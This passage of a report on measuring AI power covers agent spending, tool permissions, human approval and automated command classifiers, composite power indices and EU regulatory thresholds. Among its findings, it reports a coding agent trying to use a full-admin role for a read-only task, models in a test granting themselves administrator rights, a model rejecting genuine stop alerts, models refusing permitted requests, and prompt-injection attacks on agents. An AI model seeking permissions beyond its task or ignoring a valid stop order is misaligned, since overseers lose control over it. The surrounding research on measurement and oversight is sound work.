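Even $1.9 million is only about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for an hour of computing. Hodge's tests may miss agents that keep buying one service at one price, because such agents look like scripts. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) also uses a public registry of agents, but registration is voluntary and most agents are unregistered.

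All these figures measure past spending, not what agents could have spent. Adding up wallet balances would come closer, but the total could still be too low because developers refill the wallets. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Blockchain data also leave out agents that shop on ordinary websites with a stored card.

### Permissions on computers and networks

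An agent can act only through the tools connected to it, such as a program for sending email or operating a web browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools built to the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, who works at AISI, used a language model to sort them into tools for reading information, reasoning and taking action. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Over roughly the last year of that period, the number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578.

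These counts show what developers want agents to do, but they are only rough evidence of what agents can do. A download doesn't show whether an agent ever used the tool or whose account it could enter, and the counts leave out companies' private tools. Some tools also let agents do much more than others. An agent that can operate a browser, for example, can do almost anything a website allows a logged-in person to do. General tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.

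User settings are better evidence, though only developers can see them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's coding agent, which normally asked permission before running a command. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off these permission requests or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

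An organisation can also compare the permissions an agent has with those it needs. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Without such checks, an agent may gradually collect permissions that nobody meant to give it. An auditor could find them by listing every permission an agent has held for three months without using.

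### Approval and real review

An AI system in effect makes a decision when nobody seriously considers rejecting its recommendation, as in Dahl's XYZ Corporation. Developers publish some evidence of how often this happens, mainly how long agents work alone and how often users approve what the agents propose.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is an imperfect measure because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

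New users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead, so users who turn on automatic approval may still be checking what Claude does.

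Frequent manual approval doesn't prove that anyone is checking an AI system's recommendations. Suppose a bank employee approves 990 of a system's 1,000 loan recommendations. The employee may have checked every one and found ten mistakes, or may have clicked "approve" almost every time without reading. To find out, the bank can plant 50 recommendations that it knows are wrong. A careful reviewer might catch 45 of them, while someone who rejects 1% at random would probably catch at most one.

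The catch rate also helps estimate how many real mistakes the system made:

real mistakes ≈ mistakes caught / catch rate

If the ten original rejections were all real mistakes, a 90% catch rate means the system made about 11 mistakes and one got through. A 10% catch rate means it made about 100 and 90 got through, with the same 99% approval rate.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

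An automatic classifier called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Willison agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

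Experts also defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

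Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. A classifier now reviews the actions that users previously approved one by one. When it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer method or asks the user for permission. Approval rates will therefore become less and less useful for measuring who decides. The classifier's catch rate and how often people reverse its decisions are now better measures.

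### People reached

OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, based on its own records, which outsiders can't check. Developers could also report how much time people spend using their products. Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, so a product with far fewer users than ChatGPT may have much more influence over each of them.

Reach corresponds to what Baldwin calls domain, and it has to be combined with Dahl's M, the change in what the people reached do. If ChatGPT changed what one user in a thousand did in a given week, it would affect 1.2 million people. But if it persuaded half of them to buy a car and the other half not to, car sales would stay about the same. To influence an outcome like total car sales, it would have to sway more people one way than the other. Measuring that takes an experiment, because usage records don't show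 what people would have done otherwise.

Official surveys count businesses instead of people. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The increase shows how fast AI is spreading but not how much firms depend on it, since a firm that uses AI to edit emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

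### Whose influence is it?

When millions of copies of one model influence people, the power may belong to the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user or the system itself. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered, so existing rules don't settle who should bear the loss. Wagman suggests deciding this in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

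That may be a good rule for liability, but it doesn't measure power. A payment company might be able to block nonrefundable bookings cheaply, but it had no influence over which weekend the agent chose. A better rule for power is to assign influence to whoever can change or stop the behaviour. An investigator can test who that is by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the behaviour changes, who has influence over it |
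|---|---|
| Give the agent a different instruction | The user |
| Use the same model with different settings and tools | The company that deployed it |
| Retrain the model or replace it with another developer's | The developer, if it still controls the model |

If the agent books the right weekend once the user spells out the dates, the user had control over the result. If it gets dates wrong on every travel site but a rival's model doesn't, the developer is the one who can fix it. Often several parties could change the behaviour. The investigator should then record the influence under each party but not add the entries together, because that would count it more than once.

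The qualification about the developer matters for open-weight models because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't change or withdraw their copies. The developer's choices still affect what the copies do, but whoever runs them now has the power to alter or stop them.

An attacker can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. For Anthropic's August study, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 such attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while about 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer. Anyone who can direct an agent therefore gains the power that comes with its bank balance and permissions.

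*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. The argument is based on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans with little human involvement, and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. Treating systems as actors draws attention to influence that nobody in particular intended. But a bank can usually replace its loan software, and calling the software an actor could give the bank an excuse not to. It seems best to attribute to the system only the behaviour that no person can change or stop in time.

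### Having power, seeking it and helping others get it

Spending limits and permissions show how much power a system has, but not whether it tends to seek more. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested that tendency by having seven models administer a simulated Linux computer. In one task, a model had to create a user account that could only read log files. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if the model also gave itself permanent administrator rights, which the task did not require.

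Across 2,800 tasks, a language model judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 40. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models had similar access to the machine, so the rates reflect differences in tendency rather than in the power they held.

The rates are hard to interpret for three reasons. Gemini sometimes started the next task in the queue without being asked, which the researchers thought was often confusion rather than strategy. Grok tended to give up early on hard tasks, so it had fewer chances to misbehave. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, which may have been too few for a longer plan to develop.

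In the same test, the researchers sometimes sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, usually because it took them for a trick. Refusing suspicious messages protects an agent from attackers, but it can also lead the agent to ignore a genuine order to stop. A right to stop the agent is therefore worth little until someone has checked that the stop command works.

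A model can also shift power by helping its users. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help in changing who holds power, none of which asked for illegal or harmful methods. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They also refused 20.3% of sensitive requests unrelated to power, so much of their reluctance to help take power from others may be general caution. The study covered only first replies, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off.

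Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across the models, so a user refused by one model can often get help from another. This limits how much control any single developer has over who gains power when it makes its own model refuse.

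## Composite indices of power

A composite index combines several measurements into one score. An index of AI developers could let chips, revenue and political victories all count towards a single ranking. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the indicators, such as compute and revenue.
2. Put them on one scale, since nobody can add chips to dollars. A simple way is to give the leader 100 and everyone else a score in proportion.
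3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used about 1.19 million. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic $17 billion. If the larger developer on each indicator is set to 100, OpenAI scores 100 for compute and 59 for revenue, while Anthropic scores 70 and 100. A real index would use the same date for both indicators.

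| Weight on compute | Weight on revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 79 | 85 |
| 70% | 30% | 88 | 79 |

Anthropic leads in the first row and OpenAI in the second only because the weights differ. OpenAI ranks higher whenever compute has more than about 58% of the weight, and no measurement can establish whether compute should have that much.

The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Many indices give the lowest actor 0 and the highest 100 on each measure. With only two companies, OpenAI then gets 100 for compute and 0 for revenue, and Anthropic gets the reverse. If compute has 55% of the weight, OpenAI leads 55 to 45 on this scale, but Anthropic leads 83.5 to 81.5 on the original one.

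Adding scores also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. A developer with 100 for compute and 0 for legal permission to release its models would average 50, the same as a developer with 50 for both, even though the first could release nothing. Multiplying the scores would avoid this.

### Soldiers, steel and energy

For decades, the standard index of national power has been the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, an academic programme that collects data on wars. CINC is the unweighted average of a country's shares of six world totals. The two countries below are invented.

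| Share of the world's | Large, poor country | Small, rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 15% | 3% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 8% |
| Energy use | 5% | 8% |
| Military personnel | 14% | 3% |
| Military spending | 5% | 12% |
| **CINC** | **10.5%** | **6%** |

The rich country makes twice as much steel and spends more than twice as much on its forces, but the poor one scores far higher because three of the six indicators are counts of people. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, recounts that measures of gross resources made nineteenth-century China look like a superpower, stronger than Britain, which defeated it in both Opium Wars.

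CINC hardly measures AI. It has no indicator for chips, software or skilled researchers, so a data centre counts only through the energy it uses. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity ran all year, it would use about 17 terawatt-hours, which would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the American score. By comparison, China makes more than half of the world's steel, which adds over 8 percentage points to its score. The index also can't be applied to companies, because they have no population and usually no soldiers.

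### Subtracting what a country spends on itself

A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, therefore proposed measuring a country's net resources, its assets minus its liabilities. The liabilities include the cost of feeding, policing and protecting its own people. No dataset covers all these costs for enough countries and years, so he used a shortcut:

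net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head

Including GDP per head reduces the score of countries that must spend most of their output on basic needs. It is also a proxy for military efficiency, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power. If both countries in the table had 6% of the world's GDP, the small one would have ten times the GDP per head and so ten times the net resources.

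Reardon describes three tests Beckley made of the formula. One used case studies of long rivalries, in which the formula did much better than GDP or CINC. By the formula, Britain had three times China's power in 1870, and the Soviet Union was in long-term decline while gross measures still showed it rising. The Soviet Union spent 2 to 3% of its GDP on military research but was a generation or more behind the United States in 15 of the 20 most critical military technologies.

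Beckley also checked how often the side with the higher score won in a large set of wars and disputes. His formula predicted 70% of outcomes correctly, compared with 64% for both GDP and CINC. His measure also fitted the data better when he substituted it for the ones used in earlier studies. Reardon found the gains in both tests modest and thought that Beckley had overstated his case in calling gross measures "logically unsound", since they had predicted nearly two thirds of outcomes.

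According to Reardon, the two kinds of measure differ mainly for countries that are both large and poor. Disputes involving China and Russia are a large share of those in which Beckley's formula does better. For most other pairs of countries, GDP may be good enough.

The formula also has implicit weights. GDP × GDP per head equals GDP² ÷ population, which gives GDP an exponent of 2 and population an exponent of −1. A state that lost half its people but none of its output would double its score. Subtracting costs is a good idea, but it doesn't require these particular exponents.

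The choice of GDP measure also makes a large difference. In 2025 the United States had a GDP of about $30 trillion and 340 million people, and China had about $19 trillion and 1.4 billion people. By these figures, the United States has ten times China's net resources. Adjusting for lower prices in China raises its GDP to about $41 trillion and cuts the American advantage to just over two to one.

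### Could companies have a net measure?

Beckley's formula would not work for AI developers. Its equivalent, revenue times revenue per employee, would mostly give higher scores to companies with fewer staff, even though staff are not a frontier developer's main expense.

His reasoning is more useful. The closest thing a developer has to a population that it must feed is its users, since every answer they receive takes up chips. One could therefore define

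net compute = compute available − compute needed to serve current users

Suppose a hypothetical developer A has 2 million H100-equivalents and needs 1.4 million to serve its users, while developer B has 1.2 million and needs 0.4 million. A is well ahead in total compute, but B has 800,000 left for research and A has only 600,000. The compute left for research would be a better indicator of who could train the next leading model than total compute.

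An index that counts users only as a liability would be a worse guide to influence, because users pay the developer, and those who come to depend on its model give it power over them. A government can't easily stop supporting its citizens, but a developer can limit free accounts overnight and use the chips for something else.

A net measure of money is easier to calculate. Anthropic's cash, credit and share sale exceed the commitments it must pay within a year by about $157 billion, before any other income or costs. Operating profit would give a very different result, since both Anthropic and OpenAI made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. But those losses include the cost of training new models, which the companies choose to pay to stay ahead. A training run is much less clearly a liability than a state's food bill, and a developer's position in a net ranking would depend on whether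 training runs are counted as liabilities.

### The Asia Power Index

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published its Asia Power Index since 2018. It covers 27 countries and territories. Patton and Sato (2025), in *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report*, define power as a state's capacity to direct or influence other states, non-state actors and the course of events. They group 131 indicators into eight measures:

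- Resources: economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources.
- Influence: economic relationships, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence.

The overall score is a weighted average of the eight measures. Lowy chooses the weights, but readers can change them with a calculator on its website. The index improves on CINC by separating resources from influence, which lets Lowy calculate a "power gap", the difference between a country's actual score and the score predicted from its resources. India's gap is large and negative, because its diplomacy and defence ties have not kept up with its economy and armed forces.

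Makhana Mornings' *Lowy Asia Power Index 2026* (2026) gives the top five scores in the latest edition, which came out in November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| China | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| India | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Japan | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Russia | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The American lead over China, now 5.3 points, is the smallest since the index began. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Lowy as attributing this "more to Washington's missteps than Beijing's advances". China's score hardly moved, which fits that explanation. Lowy says the American military lead shrank because war had run down American weapons stocks and drawn forces to the Middle East. Analysts cited in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) likewise doubted that China was gaining what the United States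 lost.

Different weights could put China first. In the 2025 edition China led on economic capability, and in 2026 it was well ahead in diplomatic and economic relationships, so an index of those three measures alone would probably rank China first. An even smaller change in weights could reverse India's 1.9-point lead over Japan. If India were 20 points ahead on one measure and Japan 20 points ahead on another, moving 5% of the total weight from the first to the second would change the gap by 2 points and put Japan ahead.

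Some indicators are based on opinion. For 2025 Lowy added a survey in which experts rated how well each leader advanced their country's economic interests abroad. The United States came fifth, behind China, Singapore, Japan and Vietnam. The survey took place after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, so it measures how experts judged that policy at the time, not whether the tariffs won concessions from other governments.

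Taiwan's score is the most revealing one for AI. In 2025 Taiwan scored 15.7 points and ranked 14th, one place below New Zealand, even though it is home to TSMC, the chip maker that Nvidia could not easily replace. The index has 131 indicators, so an asset that nobody else can replace is averaged with tourism, embassies and troop numbers and barely affects the score. The low score may be a fair measure of the Taiwanese government's influence, since Taiwan is vulnerable and has few formal allies. But it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whose withdrawal would do the most damage to AI developers.

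### Stanford's index of national AI activity

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that covers 36 countries with 42 indicators. The indicators fall into eight groups: research, infrastructure, the economy, education, government policy, public opinion, diversity and the responsible use of AI. A panel of experts set the default weights. According to Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* page, these weights reflect the team's own assessment, and users can adjust them.

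The latest edition is *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says Stanford planned to update it by the end of 2026. Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59. Lowy also puts the United States and China in the top two places, but with almost equal scores. The two indices measure different things, but a reader who knew only that both rank national strength would get opposite impressions of how close China is to the United States.

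The tool measures vibrancy, which is different from power, and it is not presented as a measure of power in Dahl's sense. A country scores higher if its public likes AI and its research community is diverse, whether or not it has any influence abroad. The indicators for investment and infrastructure are closer to power, but they measure resources rather than power itself.

Both indices also measure whole countries, so they miss how power is distributed within them. If all the American AI developers merged into one, the power of whoever ran the new company would grow enormously, but a national total of their investment, research and chips would stay the same. Nor would a national total have changed when SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a major resource, to Anthropic. When the Department of War tried to exclude Anthropic from government business, a national total would have counted the resources of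 both as American strength.

National scores are also hard to interpret when a company's owner is in another country. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* reports that the United Kingdom ranked third in the 2024 edition. A count of British research would include work by Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but a parent company in California. A national score can't show which government, if either, could tell DeepMind what to do.

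### An index of relations between actors

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that avoids many of these faults. The index is meant to track how AI shifts power between groups in society, and it starts from relations between actors instead of totals. For every actor A that influences an actor B, it would record six things, mostly taken from Dahl: A's bases of power, A's means of using them, the scope of B's behaviour that A affects, the degree to which A changes it, the cost to A and the cost to B. The domain of A's power is the number of actors A influences.

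They name four groups as a minimum and give examples of how each influences others.

| Group | What it can use | Example of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | Teaching, research and peer review | Companies adopt the research priorities of the people who trained their staff |
| Civil society | Data, public pressure and expertise | Campaigners audit AI systems and sue over them |
| Technology sector | Money, data, compute, models and expertise | Companies fund university research and hire away researchers |
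| Governments | Laws, purchases and standards | Officials require companies to change their products |

Kim and colleagues deliberately exclude the power of AI systems themselves and study only the people and organisations that shape them. They also limit the index to power over others, but accept that it could later include control of the agenda and of people's preferences.

Kim and colleagues have not yet produced scores. Their paper covers only the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in an international handbook on composite indices. Later steps include weighting, sensitivity tests and presentation. For the remaining steps, they recommend a Delphi survey, in which experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society would answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The first round would test whether the whole idea is workable. In later rounds, the experts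 would choose actors, indicators and data sources, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers settled.

Anonymity matters because the experts would have power over one another. A campaigner may hesitate to contradict a well-known company scientist in a meeting. But even when anonymous, the experts would still have their own interests. Company staff would help decide which signs of company power count, and the experts could reach consensus by dropping the indicators that one group finds uncomfortable.

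The amount of data required is another difficulty. Four groups have 12 relations between them, counting each direction separately, and measuring each relation on six dimensions takes 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would mean 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries. Each entry for scope could list many actions, and every action needs its own degree.

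The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War involves one of the best-documented relationships in the industry, so it is a fair test of how many entries anyone could fill in.

| Dimension | Department over Anthropic | Anthropic over the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Purchases and legal powers | At first, the only model on classified networks |
| Means | Threats, the supply-chain label, exclusion | Refusal, lawsuits, public statements |
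| Scope | Contract terms, federal sales | Permitted uses of Claude |
| Degree | About zero on the two disputed limits | Apparently low, since the Department found other suppliers |
| Cost to A | Lost access to Claude, defeats in court | Feared loss of several billion dollars |
| Cost to B | Dropping limits it considered important | Finding and installing other models |

The table is useful because it separates the two directions and lists the threats alongside their poor results. But only one entry contains a sum of money, and that sum is a feared loss rather than an actual one. The other entries are descriptions, and turning them into numbers would require expert judgment at every step.

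The last row also shows an ambiguity in the proposal. Kim and colleagues define the cost to B as the cost of complying with A in one place and as the cost of refusing in another. A high cost of complying makes B more likely to resist, which lowers A's power, while a high cost of refusing makes B more likely to give in. An index therefore needs to include both costs, with opposite signs. The table uses the cost of complying, but the several billion dollars that Anthropic feared losing was the cost of refusing.

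Kim and colleagues already see the largest disparities in power between technology companies and everyone else, and they think the companies are gaining. They cite falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. They may be right, but these are all changes in the bases of power, and their framework is meant to go beyond that kind of evidence. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help universities and small firms.

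### Is a total worth having?

Baldwin thinks it is futile to add power up into a single total, because there is no common unit for comparing power over one actor on one subject with power over another. Kim and colleagues agree that it is "futile" and list the mistakes he warns against, including starting from an incomplete idea of power, reducing power to one number and treating resources as the whole of it. Yet they call their proposal a composite indicator, and say that one could in theory add a company's relations together into an overall profile.

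Kim and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an index. First, democracy depends on spreading power among institutions, so citizens need a way to see whether AI is concentrating it. Second, officials and journalists pay attention to simple numbers, such as the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration. Kim and colleagues also point to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness and seems to have encouraged them to disclose more.

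The democratic argument supports measuring power regularly, but not combining the measurements into one score. A parliament worried about one company's hold over universities needs to see that relation, and an average could hide it behind the company's weakness in court. The practical argument is stronger, since a table with 936 entries will not make headlines. But the comparisons with the HHI and the transparency index make the proposal look better than it is. The HHI works because every share is a percentage of one market, and the transparency index counts disclosures that outsiders can check. Power has no common unit, and outsiders cannot check it in this way. A power score that attracted as much attention would also give companies a reason to improve whatever the experts had chosen to count.

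Kim and colleagues partly address this by proposing to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for every pair of actors, and a written report on what the numbers leave out. They do not aim to eliminate disparities, since governments, for example, should have more power over regulation than companies do. Published this way, the index would be useful for tracking how the relation between two actors changes over time, which does not require converting different kinds of power into a common unit.

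If one company scores higher than another on every indicator of its power over the same group, it ranks higher whatever the weights. When each company leads on some indicators, the publisher can state the weight at which the order changes, such as the 58% for compute in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can then decide whether compute matters that much.

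## Data and thresholds for monitoring

A regulator has to choose the weights itself rather than leave them to readers, because it must decide which companies have to follow which rules. Three European Union laws base that decision partly on numerical thresholds, and the early results of applying them to AI services show how well simple thresholds work. A public body or research group could track the same numbers every quarter, along with others that no law uses yet.

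### The numbers in European law

| Law | Main threshold | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | €7.5 billion turnover or €75 billion market value, plus 45 million end users and 10,000 business users | Google Search | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | ChatGPT's search function | People who use ChatGPT without searching |
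| AI Act | 10²⁵ operations to train a model | Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ | ESM3, at 10²⁴ |

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses can hardly avoid when they want to reach customers. Its thresholds are based on turnover and users in the EU, and a company must normally have met them for three years. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains why no cloud company had met them. Amazon Web Services has about 28% of the world's cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 21%, but they sell mostly through contracts with whole companies, so individual users are hard to count.

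The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also use its judgment to designate a gatekeeper, based on factors such as switching costs and how long a company has held its position. It opened investigations of the two cloud services in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. It found that the services' proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave, and that investment in AI was strengthening their hold on customers.

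In its cloud investigations, the Commission used judgment to identify cases that the numerical thresholds had missed, but the process was slow. A company that meets the numerical thresholds has two months to report it, and the Commission then has 45 working days to act, about four months in all. The cloud investigations took nearly 13 months, and the companies have another six months to comply.

The EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI among the services it covers, but it does list search engines. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think that ChatGPT could eventually become a gatekeeper as a search engine. OpenAI's value is many times the €75 billion threshold, but ChatGPT's search function is new and may not have had enough users for the required three years.

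The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, based on OpenAI's own user numbers (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). From January 2027, the Act will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to elections, minors and public security, among other things.

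Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because many conversations involve no search. The threshold also does not measure hours of use. If 10 million programmers each spent 20 hours a week with a coding agent, they would use it for more hours in total than 45 million people who each spent an hour a week with a chatbot, but only the chatbot would reach the threshold.

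The AI Act applies its threshold to models instead of companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, so wrong classifications can be corrected.

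The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it falls below the compute threshold. The criteria include test results, the type of data the model handles and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a model that designs proteins, even though its training used only a tenth of the threshold amount of compute.

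A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, used 50 times the threshold. At that growth rate, a developer nearly two and a half years behind would still exceed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The law requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary but gives no formula for doing so. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still lists 10²⁵.

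### Where quarterly data could come from

| Source | What it can show | Usual delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Revenue, spending commitments, large shareholders | Up to 6 weeks after the quarter | Private companies such as OpenAI |
| Chip sales | New computing capacity | 1 to 2 months, and up to 9 for estimates of who uses it | Chips sold but not yet running |
| Satellite images and power permits | Size and timing of data centres | Weeks for images; permits come before construction | Who rents the chips inside |
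| Usage panels | What people use, and how often | Several months | Business use and countries outside the panel |
| Procurement records | Governments' purchases of AI | Days in the US, but 90 days for military contracts | Classified work and actual spending |
| Disclosures required by law | EU users, models above the training threshold | Up to 6 months for users, 2 weeks for models | Notices about models are confidential |

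Permits and satellite images are the only sources in the table that regularly give warning before a company has the resource. Epoch AI uses them to track individual sites, including one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It estimates that the site cost $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. But a satellite image of Colossus 1 would have looked the same before and after SpaceX leased it to Anthropic, so researchers still need contracts to find out who is using a building.

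Sales data can be a late indicator of new chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so anyone relying on sales to monitor chips would have missed them.

Panels track what a sample of people do over time. One Epoch AI dataset covers the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 Americans from December 2022 to December 2025. With a random sample of that size, an estimate that 20% of people use a product for some purpose has a margin of error of about one percentage point. That is accurate enough to detect large changes, but a panel of ChatGPT users can't show how many people chose a rival product.

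Procurement records often give the maximum value of a contract, like the "up to $200 million" in Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, but actual payments may be much lower. The records are useful for measuring power because they identify which agencies rely on which developer, so a researcher could count the agencies that rely on only one.

Regulators can see more than the public can. Developers must keep records of the compute and energy used to train their models and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these rules. The office could publish quarterly totals for the industry without identifying any company, which would let outsiders check their estimates.

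### Publishing training compute

On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems, called on AI companies to publish how much compute they used to train each model. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary of the proposal, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could do this immediately because they already need the figures for regulators. She quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei promising openness and proposes publishing the figures as a first step.

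The companies now disclose very little of this. None has directly reported the training compute of any of the leading models on Our World in Data's timeline, and nearly all those from the past year lack even a rough estimate. Ritchie says the existing estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, so a model estimated at 10²⁶ operations might have used about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the AI Act's threshold, or 3 × 10²⁷, far above it.

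*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be because the index added indicators and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

Ritchie wants the figures mainly to find out what drives progress. If progress comes mostly from more compute, the time needed to build chip factories and power plants will limit its speed, but if it comes mostly from better methods, it could go much faster. The answer also matters for monitoring power, because chip counts would give little warning of a lead that came from secret methods.

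A reader of Ritchie's post objected that companies may count operations differently. A common definition would mostly solve this problem. Rivals might also learn from the figures how efficient a developer's methods are, which may be why Anthropic removed similar details from METR's assessment. Publishing the figures a quarter late would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Training compute is a narrow measure of power because it covers one model and leaves out the chips that serve customers or run research experiments. A quarterly figure for all the compute a developer uses, split between research and serving customers, would be more useful. OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical capacity come closest, but they don't show how much goes to each use.

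### How companies can change the number and keep the power

A measure tends to become unreliable when companies have a reason to game it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in British monetary policy. Each of the following manoeuvres would defeat at least one of the measures in use.

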